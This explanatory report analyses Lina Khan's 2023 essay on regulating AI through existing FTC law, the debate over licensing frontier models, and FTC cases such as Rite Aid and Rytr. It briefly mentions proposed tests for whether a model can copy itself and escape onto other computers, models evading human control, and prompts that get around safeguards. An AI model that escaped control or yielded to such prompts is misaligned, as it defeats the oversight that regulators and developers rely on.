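# Lina Khan's "We Must Regulate A.I. Here's How" and the case for regulating AI under existing law

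## What Khan argued in May 2023 and the law behind it

Lina Khan, an American legal scholar, chaired the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) from June 2021 to January 2025. According to the FTC's own history, Congress created the agency in 1914 to prevent unfair methods of competition, and in 1938 added a broad ban on unfair and deceptive practices, which gave it a second mandate, consumer protection. In *We Must Regulate A.I. Here's How*, a guest essay published in the New York Times on May 3, 2023, Khan argued that both mandates already covered artificial intelligence and that her agency would enforce them. This report uses the term "existing-authority approach" for governing AI by enforcing existing laws through existing agencies and courts. Later debate contrasted this approach with a licensing regime, under which a developer would need government approval before training or releasing certain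 AI models.

The essay came five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the chatbot that made AI a mass-market product, as Fortune (2023) noted in its report on Khan's argument. In April, Khan had taken the same position on automated decisions in the *Joint Statement on Enforcement Efforts Against Discrimination and Bias in Automated Systems*, which she signed with Rohit Chopra of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, Kristen Clarke of the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division and Charlotte Burrows of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. They wrote that existing legal authorities apply to automated systems just as they apply to other practices. They cited, for example, the rule that a lender cannot defend a credit denial by saying its model is too complex or opaque to explain, and the Justice Department's position in federal court that the Fair Housing Act applies to tenant-screening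 software. In the FTC press release, Khan said that "there is no AI exemption to the laws on the books." The joint statement had no legal force and, according to its closing note, created no new rights or obligations.

### Web 2.0 and the market for AI inputs

Khan opened her argument with the mid-2000s, when Facebook, Google and other young companies offered services that seemed free. She wrote that the companies made money by tracking the people and businesses that used those services, then protected their position by buying rivals or excluding them. The FTC later found reason to believe that several of them had broken the law. Khan argued that policy choices shaped this outcome, which was not inevitable, and that officials in 2023 faced another such choice. She used the comparison to argue for acting early, but it also exposes a weakness in her case. The FTC had its two mandates throughout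 the Web 2.0 years, so the episode suggests that legal authority does little good if an agency uses it late or sparingly.

The first risk she named was market concentration. A handful of companies control the cloud services, computing power and stores of data that start-ups need to build AI tools. Those companies could refuse to supply firms that compete with them further down the supply chain, or sell to them on worse terms, and so decide which firms succeed.

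The Sherman Act covers anticompetitive combinations and monopolization, and the Clayton Act prohibits acquisitions that may substantially lessen competition (FTC, 2025). A cloud provider that cut off a start-up to protect its own AI product might face a monopolization claim. If it bought the start-up instead, the Clayton Act's merger test would apply, and for a large enough deal both companies would have to notify the FTC and the Justice Department and wait before closing. Size alone violates neither statute, so an enforcer acting against a company with most of the world's AI chips would have to identify something the company did with them.

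Khan's other worry about competition was software that sets prices, for anything from laundry detergent to bowling lane reservations. Such software can make it easier for rivals to collude, and it also lets a seller charge each customer a different price. The Sherman Act covers collusion when rivals agree to it, but it is much harder to apply when several programs produce high prices without any agreement. The FTC describes the Clayton Act as barring only "certain forms" of price discrimination, and those provisions mainly protect competition among businesses, so they do little for a shopper who is shown a higher price than a neighbor.

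Section 5 of the FTC Act gives the agency a broader tool for some of these gaps. It bans "unfair methods of competition," which include every violation of the Sherman and Clayton Acts and can extend to other conduct. In *FTC Chair Khan on the Enforcement Policy Regarding Unfair Methods of Competition*, Khan complained that the agency had let this power go largely unused for decades. An earlier policy had confined it to a narrower set of cases, and in November 2022 the FTC issued a new statement declaring that it would use its full statutory authority. The extent of that authority is still in dispute. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, objects in *Section 5 of the FTC Act* (2026) that ambiguous criteria raise compliance costs and chill legitimate competition. Interest in the power has outlasted Khan's term. Law360's *FTC's Meador Wants To Reassert Standalone Authority* reported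 in September 2026 that Mark Meador, a Republican commissioner, had sketched an ambitious plan for using it.

### Fraud and the "upstream firms"

Khan wrote that generative AI "risks turbocharging fraud." A chatbot may not replace a professional writer, but it can quickly and cheaply produce a more convincing message than the average con artist can. Scammers could use a person's social media posts to write emails targeting that person, fill websites with fake reviews, and use cloned voices for extortion.

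The ban on deceptive practices, also in Section 5, easily covers the scammer. A representation, omission or practice is deceptive if it is material and likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances, whether or not the seller intended to deceive. "Material" means likely to affect what the consumer does or decides about a product. Under its policy statement on deception, the FTC judges reasonableness from the standpoint of a particular group if the seller targets that group, which matters when software can tailor a pitch to elderly people or recent immigrants.

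Khan went further in one sentence, writing that the FTC would look "not just at the fly-by-night scammers" but also at the "upstream firms" whose tools they use. Holding a toolmaker responsible for harm that others do with its tool is called upstream liability, and the essay gives no legal theory for it. FTC staff had offered one six weeks earlier in *Chatbots, deepfakes, and voice clones*, a blog post that WilmerHale's *FTC Warns Companies of the Potentially Deceptive Uses of AI Tools* (2023) dates to March 20. According to the post, the Act can apply to anyone who makes, sells or uses a tool "effectively designed to deceive," even if deception is not its intended or only purpose. The staff told developers to consider foreseeable misuse at the design stage and not to sell the product if the risk was high enough. They said that warning customers would hardly be sufficient, and that safeguards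 should be built in and hard for a third party to remove. A second FTC staff post, published two days before Khan's essay, likewise told companies to include foreseeable downstream uses in their risk assessments.

A toolmaker usually tells the scammer's victim nothing, so a claim of deception against it is awkward. The other half of the consumer-protection ban, on unfair practices, fits better. Congress wrote the unfairness test into the statute in 1994, after complaints that the FTC had stretched the word too far. The test has three parts, and the agency must satisfy all of them:

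- the practice causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers;
- consumers cannot reasonably avoid that injury themselves;
- benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh it.

If a voice-cloning service does not check whose voice a customer uploads, losses to impostors may be large, and the people who answer the calls can do little to avoid them. The dispute would be over the third part of the test, which weighs the harm against the benefits. Software made for imitating strangers has few benefits, while a general chatbot that writes millions of legitimate emails has many. The case against the maker weakens as the range of uses widens, unless the agency can show that a cheap safeguard would have prevented the injury without much burden on honest users. Khan's sentence did not specify where she would draw that line. The FTC later tested the theory against Rytr, the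 maker of an AI writing tool.

### Discrimination and privacy

Khan wrote that companies were training AI tools on huge amounts of largely unchecked data. She warned that errors and bias in the data could shut people out of jobs, housing or services, and that private emails and chats could be exposed. She argued that existing laws against discrimination would apply, as would existing limits on the exploitative collection or use of personal data.

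The FTC already had a privacy remedy suited to machine learning. Chopra and colleagues pointed out that the agency had required firms to destroy algorithms built on data they should not have collected, and linked to two cases, one against the developer of a photo app and one against the company formerly known as Weight Watchers. Losing an algorithm this way could hurt an AI developer more than a fine.

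Enforcement of discrimination law is split among more agencies. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission covers hiring, the Justice Department covers housing among other fields, and the FTC can enforce the Equal Credit Opportunity Act against some lenders. It was uncertain whether Section 5 itself prohibits discrimination. In April 2023 Chopra and colleagues cited an FTC warning that using automated tools with discriminatory impacts may violate the FTC Act. That reading was new; a majority of commissioners had first adopted an "unfair discrimination" claim, over two dissents, in an October 2022 settlement with a car dealer.

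In August 2026 the agency, now under Chairman Andrew Ferguson, disowned this position in the *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and “Unfair Discrimination” Claims*. The commissioners stated that Section 5 contains no antidiscrimination cause of action and that the agency would no longer bring disparate-impact claims, which rest on unequal outcomes without proof of intent. The vote was 2–0, according to the FTC's announcement, and the agency will continue to bring claims of intentional discrimination in credit. American Banker's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* adds that disparate impact remains part of federal employment law, since no agency can repeal a statute. But biased algorithms usually produce unequal outcomes without anyone intending them, so at the FTC the change removes most of what Khan had promised on discrimination.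 Congress had not changed Section 5 in the meantime. The policy statement does not bind the agency, and a later commission could reverse the position again.

### IBM and AT&T

Near the end, Khan cited two historical cases as evidence that enforcement can help an industry grow. In the late 1960s, IBM was under antitrust scrutiny and began to unbundle its software, selling it separately from its computers. Khan credited this with catalyzing the American software industry and creating trillions of dollars of growth. The government also forced AT&T to open its patents to others. She wrote that decades of innovation followed and many young firms expanded.

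Both examples suit her point about inputs. In each, a dominant company held something that outsiders needed, and government pressure opened access to it. A modern counterpart might be an order that a cloud company sell computing power to rival AI developers on equal terms. Khan's claim that the government's actions led to growth is harder to judge, because she asserted it in two sentences and did not consider how much of the growth would have come anyway as computers got cheaper. The precedents also support only the competition half of her essay and don't show whether the FTC can stop voice-cloning fraud or a biased hiring tool.

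### How a case runs, and what it can yield

Most FTC investigations start in private. To look into a suspected unfair or deceptive practice, staff use a civil investigative demand, which can require documents and testimony, as a subpoena can, and also written answers to questions. The recipient may ask the commissioners to narrow or cancel the demand. If the recipient refuses to comply, the FTC must ask a federal court to enforce it. The agency can also open a Section 6(b) study, which compels companies to supply information without accusing them of anything.

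If the commissioners then have "reason to believe" that someone is breaking the law, they may issue a complaint. The company can settle by signing a consent agreement, without admitting liability, and the public has 30 days to comment before the order becomes final. If the company contests the complaint, an administrative law judge inside the agency hears the case. Either side can appeal to the full Commission, which can order the company to cease and desist. The company can then challenge that order in a federal court of appeals.

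The order is often weaker than people expect, because Section 5 carries no civil penalty for a first violation. A company faces penalties if it later breaks the order, or if it knowingly violates a specific rule that the FTC had already written. Writing a rule takes time because the agency must first have reason to believe that a practice is prevalent and must offer hearings with some right of cross-examination. Other companies can face penalties for copying a practice that the Commission has condemned in a litigated case, but only if they had actual knowledge of that decision. Consumers and state governments cannot sue under the FTC Act, although they can bring antitrust suits for triple damages.

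For years the FTC had a quicker way to recover money. Section 13(b) of the Act lets it ask a federal court directly for an injunction, and courts had been ordering repayment along with the injunctions. The Congressional Research Service's *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) calls this the agency's primary means of obtaining money for first-time violations. The Supreme Court ended the practice two years before Khan's essay, in *AMG Capital Management, LLC v. Federal Trade Commission* (2021). A lower court had ordered Scott Tucker, whose companies made payday loans, to pay $1.27 billion, and the justices unanimously reversed. They reasoned that an injunction addresses ongoing or future conduct, and that Congress was unlikely to have set conditions on repayment in Section 19 if Section 13(b) already allowed it without any.

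The remaining route to monetary relief, Section 19, is slow. The FTC must first win a final administrative order, wait out any appeals, and then prove in court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. It can seek repayment more directly when a company has violated one of its rules. A crude scam would probably meet the Section 19 standard, but releasing a chatbot with thin safeguards probably would not, even if the FTC had proved the release unfair. In April 2026, *FTC Oversight Hearing* (2026) still listed a bipartisan push to restore monetary relief among the things to watch for. Khan's essay doesn't mention these limits on monetary relief. She called the agency "well equipped with legal jurisdiction," which refers to what it may investigate and prosecute and gives little idea of what a company stands to lose.

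### What the essay leaves out

Despite its title, the essay proposes no new regulation. It does not call for a bill or a new agency, and it does not discuss licensing. The law firm Epstein Becker Green, in its commentary *When Innovation Outpaces Regulation*, interpreted the essay as a bid by the FTC to become one of AI's main regulators in the absence of a federal AI law. When Khan explained her aims to an audience at a Manhattan bookstore later that spring, her message, according to CIO Dive, was that AI companies were not operating in a regulatory vacuum.

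The essay also doesn't discuss catastrophic risk or people losing control of AI systems. Fortune opened its report by contrasting Khan's concerns with warnings that AI might overpower its creators, but Khan didn't draw that contrast herself. The harms she described, such as exclusion, price-fixing, fraud, bias and surveillance, were all ones that companies or criminals already inflicted by other means. Her legal argument works well for these harms because the statutes were written with them in mind. It offers much less guidance on a danger that would have to be stopped before anyone was injured. The FTC can act against a practice "likely to cause" substantial injury without waiting for victims, but it has no general power to inspect a model before release.

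Khan argued that existing law applies to AI. She did not claim that it would be enough, and her essay does not make a case against licensing. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked the Senate for a licensing agency about two weeks after the essay appeared, so she could not have been answering him.

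## The proposal for a licensing agency and the first replies to Khan, 2023–2024

On May 16, 2023, thirteen days after Khan's essay appeared, a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee held a hearing on rules for AI. Its chairman, Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut, began by playing a speech written by ChatGPT and read by software that cloned his voice. The witnesses were Altman; Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of current AI; and Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer. Nobody mentioned Khan, according to the transcript in the Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), but senators and witnesses made most of the arguments that people later used in debating whether to license AI or enforce existing law.

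### What the witnesses asked for

Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana asked each witness for specific rules, and Altman proposed three. He said Congress should create an agency that licenses "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and can revoke the license. He also wanted the agency to require models to pass safety tests before release, such as a test of whether a model can copy itself and escape onto other computers. Independent experts would then audit the results. In his opening statement, Altman had suggested licensing both the development and the release of such models.

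He was less definite about which models would need a license. When Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia pressed him, he said the easiest threshold to set was the amount of computing power that went into a model, although it would have to change as methods improved. He preferred a threshold based on capability, such as a model that can influence a person's behavior or beliefs, or one that could help create new biological agents. The first example fits poorly with his earlier statement to Senator Mazie Hirono of Hawaii that the license was "not for what these models are capable of today" but for much more powerful systems to come. Marcus had cited an unpublished study in which opinionated language models changed users' views, so a persuasion threshold might already have covered ChatGPT.

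Marcus wanted a regulator with a wider remit. He said several agencies, including the FTC and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), could help respond to the dangers he described, but he thought the risks were too numerous and the technology was moving too fast for each agency to handle its own share. He contrasted a new Cabinet-level organization with a model in which "we stick to only existing law." He modeled his proposal on the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Before releasing a system to roughly 100 million people, a company would have to present a safety case, with evidence that the benefits outweigh the harms, to qualified outside reviewers. The agency would monitor the system after release and could order a recall. Because the requirement depended on the number of users, it would apply to a weak but popular chatbot but not to a powerful model that a company kept for its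 own use.

IBM opposed a new agency, at least at first. Montgomery argued that rules should govern particular uses of AI, not the technology itself, and that existing regulators had made clear that they could act in their own fields. Senator Chris Coons of Delaware replied that those regulators lacked resources and many of the legal powers they needed. Montgomery agreed, and when Senator Cory Booker of New Jersey later asked whether she could imagine a specialized agency as well, she said "absolutely." Coons had identified a real weakness in relying on existing authority. Section 5, for example, does not provide for fines for a first violation.

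Josh Hawley of Missouri, the senior Republican on the subcommittee, distrusted agencies, whether existing or new, because he thought the industries they oversee usually end up controlling them. He proposed letting people sue AI companies in federal court, a remedy that the FTC Act lacks. Marcus objected that litigation can take a decade. Hawley answered that the threat of a lawsuit is powerful in itself.

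In September 2023 Blumenthal and Hawley released a framework for legislation that combined these ideas. It included a new AI agency, licensing requirements and greater liability for developers, according to *We Absolutely Do Not Need an FDA for AI* (Mangu-Ward, 2024). Hawley had warned four months earlier that agencies get captured, but he now backed a licensing agency, with liability as a second check on the companies. Blumenthal had also been doubtful, telling the witnesses that Congress could create ten new agencies, but that the companies would "run circles around them" if the agencies lacked money and scientific expertise.

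### The argument of *Frontier AI Regulation*

In July 2023, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) made the fullest case for licensing in *Frontier AI Regulation*. They defined frontier models as highly capable general-purpose models that could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon or evading human control. The 24 authors, not all of whom endorsed every claim, included academics and employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. OpenAI posted the paper on its website (*Frontier AI regulation*, 2023).

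The argument starts from the difficulty of knowing what a model can do. Some abilities appear suddenly as models grow, and users find others after release, as when they discovered that telling a model to reason step by step improved its answers. Safeguards are unreliable because people keep finding prompts that get around them. A model can also spread beyond its developer's control. In February 2023 Meta let researchers apply for access to its language model LLaMA, and within a week users had posted the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, on several websites. Anderljung and colleagues concluded that rules for particular sectors, such as policing or infrastructure, would not cover some of the most severe risks, since anyone might gain access to a dangerous ability.

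They recommended safety standards and reporting to the government as a foundation. An agency could punish companies that didn't comply, but only after a violation, so they offered licensing as a way to prevent violations. A license to deploy a model would resemble the approval a drug needs before sale. A license to develop one would go further, and might require the company to protect the model against theft and assess its risks before training began. They thought a development license might be necessary because thieves can take a model before release, and because companies use models internally long before selling them. They pointed out that the US government already controls some research this way, requiring a special certificate for experimental aircraft and registration and inspections for people who handle certain dangerous pathogens.

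The proposal is milder than the word "licensing" suggests. If tests found no severe risk but left real doubt, a developer could still release the model under closer monitoring for perhaps 12 months. Developers would have to keep a model off the market only if it had severe risks that nobody could confidently reduce. The authors wrote that licensing the AI systems of 2023 might impose burdens disproportionate to their risks, and they took no position on whether a new or existing agency should be in charge. Whether to require licenses is therefore a separate question from whether to create an agency, although Altman and Marcus had asked for both together.

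### How the two approaches differ

| | Existing-authority approach | Licensing regime |
|---|---|---|
| When the government acts | Usually after release, once an agency learns of harm or likely harm | Before release, and possibly before training |
| Who carries the burden of proof | The agency must show that a company broke the law | The developer must show that its model meets the safety standard |
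| What triggers action | Suspected illegal conduct by a company of any size | A model that crosses a threshold of computing power or capability |
| Which harms it covers | Fraud, collusion, discrimination, privacy violations and other harms that statutes already address | Mainly severe risks to public safety |
| What expertise it needs | Lawyers and investigators with technical help | Scientists who can test the most advanced models |
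| How it affects small firms | They must obey the same laws, and antitrust cases may open markets to them | Those below the threshold escape it, while those above it face costs that large firms bear more easily |
| Whether Congress must act | No, though it could add money and remedies | Yes |

The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is inconclusive. A chatbot stays on the market if the FTC cannot show that it is likely to cause substantial injury, but under Marcus's version of licensing, a developer has to keep its chatbot off the market if it cannot show that the chatbot is safe. Which approach a person prefers therefore depends heavily on whether they think it is worse to wrongly release a model or to wrongly block one. Anderljung and colleagues fall in between, since they would let developers release doubtful models on conditions.

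Congress can create a licensing agency without giving up enforcement of existing law. Anderljung and colleagues meant their rules to complement action on the harms of existing AI, and Altman conceded that those harms did not call for a licensing agency. A government could prosecute voice-cloning fraud under Section 5 and also license models that might help someone build a weapon.

The approaches do conflict on market concentration. Booker asked Altman whether he worried that so few companies could build the leading models. Altman saw both dangers and benefits. One benefit, he said, was that regulators would have fewer developers to watch closely, though he added that there must be enough of them to give consumers a choice. Khan had made concentration the first risk in her essay. If a small group of developers is easier to supervise, a licensing agency has some reason to tolerate a concentrated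 market that an antitrust agency would try to break up.

### Replies to Khan's essay

The AI Now Institute, a nonprofit research group, took the position closest to Khan's. In its report *Confronting Tech Power*, Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West, both former FTC officials, argued that the agency could apply its antitrust and consumer-protection authority to generative AI without new legislation. They were not responding to Khan's essay, but they shared its premise. They were right about investigations, which the FTC can start without permission from Congress, and by July 2023 it had sent a demand to OpenAI. The case for relying on existing authority is weaker for remedies.

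Daniel Gilman, a former FTC official at the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a think tank often skeptical of antitrust intervention, doubted that the essay said much. In ICLE's *Artificial Intelligence Meets Organic Folly*, he wrote that he could find neither the regulatory issue nor the "here's how" that Khan's title promised, only a call for vigilance. His criticism of the title is fair, but it is less fair to the essay as a whole, because the laws Khan wanted to apply already contain standards.

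Others took the same vagueness as a warning. In a passage in ICLE's *Dan Gilman on AI*, the policy analyst Adam Thierer predicted that Khan's FTC and other agencies would "concoct broad theories of harm" to regulate algorithms without waiting for Congress. His concern is compatible with Gilman's, because a company that cannot tell from an agency's statements what it must do also cannot tell how far the agency intends to go. Courts limit that risk if a company fights the agency, but a start-up may settle or drop a product rather than pay for years of litigation.

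Jessica Melugin of the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, wanted the FTC to stay out of AI regulation. In *Keep the FTC's Hands off Artificial Intelligence*, published in National Review in July 2023, she rejected Khan's account of Web 2.0 as a regulatory failure. She cited Commerce Department figures that put the digital economy at $2.4 trillion in 2021, or 10.3 percent of GDP, with 8 million jobs, and noted that people who disliked its services were free not to use them. Khan had not denied that the industry grew, and the figures cannot show whether earlier enforcement would have slowed that growth or spread it among more companies. The freedom to avoid a service also doesn't help someone who answers a call from a cloned voice, because that person never chose the product.

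Melugin made a better point about the FTC's blog posts on AI, complaining that advice such as not doing "more harm than good" was too subjective to come from such a powerful agency. The unfairness test also weighs harm against benefit, but it sets further limits that a short warning to industry leaves out. She also argued that policy should respond to problems that have emerged or very probably will. That principle counts more against licensing than against Khan's approach, because an FTC case has to begin with something a particular company is doing.

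### Harm that enforcement cannot undo

Melugin thought the FTC would step in too early. Supporters of licensing objected that it would step in too late, because some harms, such as a pandemic, cannot be remedied afterward the way a refund makes up for money lost to a scam. Anderljung and colleagues described a hypothetical assistant that could design a new pathogen and order its manufacture without human help. If a company released such a system, or thieves copied it, the FTC could punish the company afterward but could not retrieve every copy. The FTC could act on likely injury, but that power would help only if it learned of the danger in time, and developers had no general duty to show it their models before release.

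This is a serious gap in the existing-authority approach, though in 2023 its size depended on a forecast of what future models could do. Anderljung and colleagues wrote that the models then in use did not yet appear to have capabilities that dangerous. They argued that the government should build its rules before such models arrived, because setting up a regulatory system takes a long time and AI was developing quickly.

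But licensing requires good tests, and regulators in 2023 did not have them. Anderljung and colleagues admitted that methods for evaluating dangerous capabilities were at an early stage. They also warned that shallow audits could give false assurance. Evaluators mostly picked a bad behavior and tried, with improvised techniques, to make the model produce it. If they failed, the model might have been safe, or they might not have found the right prompt. An agency in that position could refuse most applications or approve them on weak evidence, and approval might then persuade the public that a model was safer than the evidence showed.

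Anderljung and colleagues started from the premise that users keep discovering new abilities after a model's release, which means that even a careful test beforehand will miss some of them. They therefore wanted developers to repeat a lighter assessment regularly, for example every three months, and to be able to withdraw a model quickly. A company can do that with a model that runs on its own computers, but not with one whose weights the public has downloaded, so the test before an open release would have to be right. For this reason, they wanted developers to delay the open release of potentially dangerous models until they could show that releasing them was safe.

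None of this makes enforcement after the fact any better at preventing a catastrophe, but poor tests are a reason to fund better ones before making every frontier developer depend on them. The paper likewise prioritized near-term investment in standards and evaluation.

### Capture and the advantage of incumbents

Critics also suspected that licensing would benefit the companies asking for it. The conservative advocacy group Americans for Prosperity argued in *Congress should not create Sam Altman's regulatory moat for AI*, written the week of the hearing, that OpenAI could easily afford a license with billions of dollars behind it, while a start-up would have a reason to stay small and avoid the expense. The group also saw a threat to speech, and asked whether TUSK, a conservative search engine, would get a license for its chatbot.

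Americans for Prosperity answered the claim that AI was lawless by citing the joint statement that Khan and three other officials had signed in April. The group urged Congress to let existing agencies enforce existing laws before adding more. An opponent of regulation, it argued against a new agency using the same contrast between the two approaches that Marcus had drawn to argue for one. Khan's position let such groups oppose new legislation without defending a lawless market, even if they had little enthusiasm for her agency.

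Altman had anticipated part of the objection that licensing would shield the leading companies from competition. He told senators that the pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead, and that start-ups, researchers and open-source developers, who publish models for others to use and modify, should face lighter rules. Lighter rules would protect companies that stayed small, but a company trying to challenge OpenAI at the frontier would have to meet the full cost of a license once it became a serious competitor. Anderljung and colleagues suggested subsidies for smaller developers and conceded that licensing could concentrate power in the companies that obtained licenses.

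Another worry is regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees. At the hearing, Marcus compared a captured agency to greenwashing, because the government would appear to act while the rules mainly kept small companies out. Mangu-Ward, the editor in chief of the libertarian magazine *Reason*, argued that a few companies with a large head start would benefit from helping to write the rules. She reported that Altman had called such concerns "transparently, intellectually dishonest," though he had also said that nobody should trust one company or one person with the technology.

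Even if Altman was sincere, the companies a licensing agency regulated could capture it. An agency without its own expertise would have to rely on others, and in 2023 the companies that would need licenses held much of the knowledge about frontier models. Anderljung and colleagues proposed to reduce this risk by using independent experts, rotating staff and making officials wait before working for companies they had regulated. Companies lobby existing agencies too, but the FTC can define fraud without an AI developer's help.

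Tom Wheeler, who chaired the FCC from 2013 to 2017, had seen capture from the regulator's side. The FCC oversees more than three million licenses to use the airwaves. In Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024), Wheeler wrote that the government had expected broadcasters to promote fairness and a diversity of voices in return for their licenses. Under industry pressure, it weakened or dropped those expectations, and the licenses came to protect their holders' business interests. He also doubted that requiring a license would stop people from operating without one. The FCC had once shut down a pirate radio station run from a Brooklyn attic with a laptop and an ordinary transmitter, and he expected freely available open-source models to lead to "pirate AI".

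The comparison with radio is limited because a broadcast license has to exclude rivals and a safety license does not. Two stations cannot use the same frequency in the same place, but the FDA can approve several competing drugs. Wheeler's point about open-source models is stronger, but it depends on what those models can do. Training the most advanced models cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023, far more than someone with a laptop could usually afford. Anderljung and colleagues accepted that if such models ever became cheap to build, governments might do better to regulate their use and strengthen defenses against misuse.

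Wheeler quoted Khan's line that the laws contain no AI exemption and agreed that fraud and discrimination needed no new policy, but he thought existing law was not enough for AI's less familiar effects. For those, he wanted a new federal agency to develop binding standards with industry and civil society and apply them to every provider, large or small. He called Altman's plan two-thirds right because it included the standards and the agency, and he would have dropped only the license.

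His model was the FCC's treatment of devices that emit radio signals, such as the talking toy Tickle Me Elmo. The FCC limited the toy's effects on other users of the airwaves and left its design to the manufacturer, but the manufacturer had to meet the standard before selling it. A similar rule for AI would work much like a license to deploy, with no exemption for small developers. The agency would still need reliable tests.

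## What the FTC did with its powers over AI, 2023 to 2025

Khan's FTC first investigated OpenAI, the best-known AI company. In July 2023, about two months after her essay, it sent OpenAI a roughly 20-page civil investigative demand, which the Washington Post obtained and published. Staff wanted to know whether OpenAI had mishandled personal data or harmed people's reputations when ChatGPT made false statements about them. They also asked about a March 2023 bug that let some users see other people's chat titles and payment details, what the company checked before releasing a model, and when it had held one back because of safety risks.

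Those last questions resemble what a licensing agency would ask, except that the models were already on sale. They show that the FTC could demand safety information from a frontier developer, but it filed no complaint against OpenAI during Khan's term.

### Rite Aid

The FTC had more success with a company that used AI badly. In December 2023 it charged the pharmacy chain Rite Aid with an unfair practice for its use of facial recognition in hundreds of stores between 2012 and 2020. The system alerted employees when it matched a shopper's face to an image of someone the company suspected of shoplifting or other crimes. Many of the images were blurry, and the FTC alleged that Rite Aid had not tested the system's accuracy or properly trained the staff who acted on the alerts. Employees followed innocent customers, searched them or called the police. In one five-day period, the system produced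 more than 900 alerts in over 130 stores from New York to Seattle, all for supposed matches to a single image. False matches were more likely in stores in mostly Black and Asian areas.

Rite Aid settled with the FTC under an order that barred it from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years and made it delete the images and any algorithms built from them. The company, which was in bankruptcy, paid no fine.

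The facts of the Rite Aid case fit the unfairness test. Shoppers could not avoid a system they did not know about, and a store gains little from alerts that often flag the wrong person. The FTC could also address the racial disparity by faulting Rite Aid's carelessness, without arguing that Section 5 bans discrimination. It charged only Rite Aid, not the vendors that had supplied the technology.

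### Competition without a case

Khan set out her competition argument more fully in a March 2024 speech at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank. Some people in industry and government wanted to shield the largest American technology companies from antitrust enforcement so that they could compete with China. Khan opposed protecting such "national champions" and offered as a warning Boeing, whose quality declined after it became the only large American maker of passenger jets. She also returned to IBM and AT&T, which the government had sued even though other countries were backing champions of their own. The Boeing example supports her claim that a protected company can decay, but it is weaker evidence about AI, where several American companies were competing hard to build the most advanced systems.

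By then the FTC was looking into how independent those competitors were. In January 2024 it had opened a Section 6(b) study and ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI to provide information about their partnerships. Microsoft had invested in OpenAI, while Amazon and Google had each invested in Anthropic. The staff report, published on January 17, 2025, three days before the change of administration, described how the cloud companies had obtained shares of their partners' revenue or profits and certain rights to be consulted or exercise control. The AI developers had also agreed to spend much of the investment on their investors' cloud services. Staff warned that these terms could make it harder for a developer to switch suppliers, limit other start-ups' access to computing power and engineers, and give the cloud companies sensitive information about their partners' technology.

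Khan had described this problem with inputs in her essay, and the report documented it with evidence from the contracts. The report did not find that any partnership broke the law, and the FTC did not sue to undo one. By the end of her term, the FTC had a better account of market concentration, the first risk she had named, but had not remedied it.

### Operation AI Comply

The FTC (2024) announced five cases on September 25, 2024, as Operation AI Comply. Three were against sellers of business opportunities (Ascend Ecom, Ecommerce Empire Builders and FBA Machine), which the FTC accused of promising customers large incomes from online stores run with the help of AI. The FTC's legal theory was ordinary deception, and Reed Smith's *Rewriting Rytr* quotes FTC staff calling such schemes "oldies."

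The fourth company, DoNotPay, had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer." The FTC alleged that DoNotPay had never tested whether its chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer. According to the FTC's *Operation AI Comply* (2024), the company also told small businesses that its service could check their websites for legal violations and save them legal fees. In the settlement, DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000, warn certain subscribers and stop making such claims. Nelson Mullins' *Rytr or Wrong* notes that the commissioners voted 5–0 in these cases but 3–2 in the fifth.

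### Rytr and the limits of upstream liability

The fifth case tested Khan's warning to "upstream firms." Rytr sold a writing assistant with 43 uses, including emails, blog posts and story plots. From April 2021, one of these uses was "Testimonial & Review." A subscriber typed a product's name or keywords, chose a tone and a language, and received up to three draft reviews. A subscription with unlimited output cost $29 a month.

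The FTC alleged that the drafts contained specific details unrelated to anything the user had typed, so they would almost certainly be false for the person posting them. Twenty-four subscribers had each generated more than 10,000 reviews. The complaint describes one who generated over 83,000 for packing and moving services.

The majority (Khan, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya) alleged two violations based on these facts. The first was that Rytr had supplied the "means and instrumentalities" of deception. Under this old doctrine, a supplier is liable for equipping others to deceive. The second was that Rytr had engaged in an unfair practice, because the tool was likely to "pollute the marketplace with a glut of fake reviews." Both charges relied on the claim that the review tool had "no or de minimis" legitimate use. If that was true, there were no benefits to weigh against the harm, and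 selling the tool was much like selling a device made for cheating.

The two Republican commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, dissented in statements that the Federal Register (2024) printed in full. Ferguson traced the doctrine to a 1922 Supreme Court case about a company that falsely labeled its clothing as wool. The shops knew the labels were false, but their customers did not. Courts later applied the doctrine to punchboards made for illegal lotteries and to the organizers of pyramid schemes, who pass false sales material down to their recruits. Ferguson argued that Rytr had made no false statement and that an honest customer could use its tool for a first draft. He said the majority's theory would also make the makers of pencils, printers and word processors liable.

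Ferguson accepted a limited form of upstream liability, in which a company may be liable for a product with both lawful and unlawful uses if it knows, or has reason to know, that the customer will use it to break the law. His example was a clockmaker that licensed its trademark to another firm, knew the firm was using it to mislead buyers, and did nothing. He added that the FTC had conceded the point earlier in 2024, when it dropped a version of its impersonation rule that might have caught unwitting suppliers and proposed one that required knowledge. *Letter to FTC on Rytr Order* (2024), from the software trade group SIIA, quoted Khan's example from that debate, a developer who "knew or should have known" that scammers would use its software for making deepfakes of tax officials. SIIA objected that the Rytr complaint went well beyond this.

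Holyoak attacked the unfairness charge. She wrote that the FTC had no evidence that anyone had posted any of the drafts, so the injury was speculative. She also thought the majority ignored the tool's benefits. For instance, a draft review of a dog shampoo might mention shedding and remind the owner that the pet had begun to shed more.

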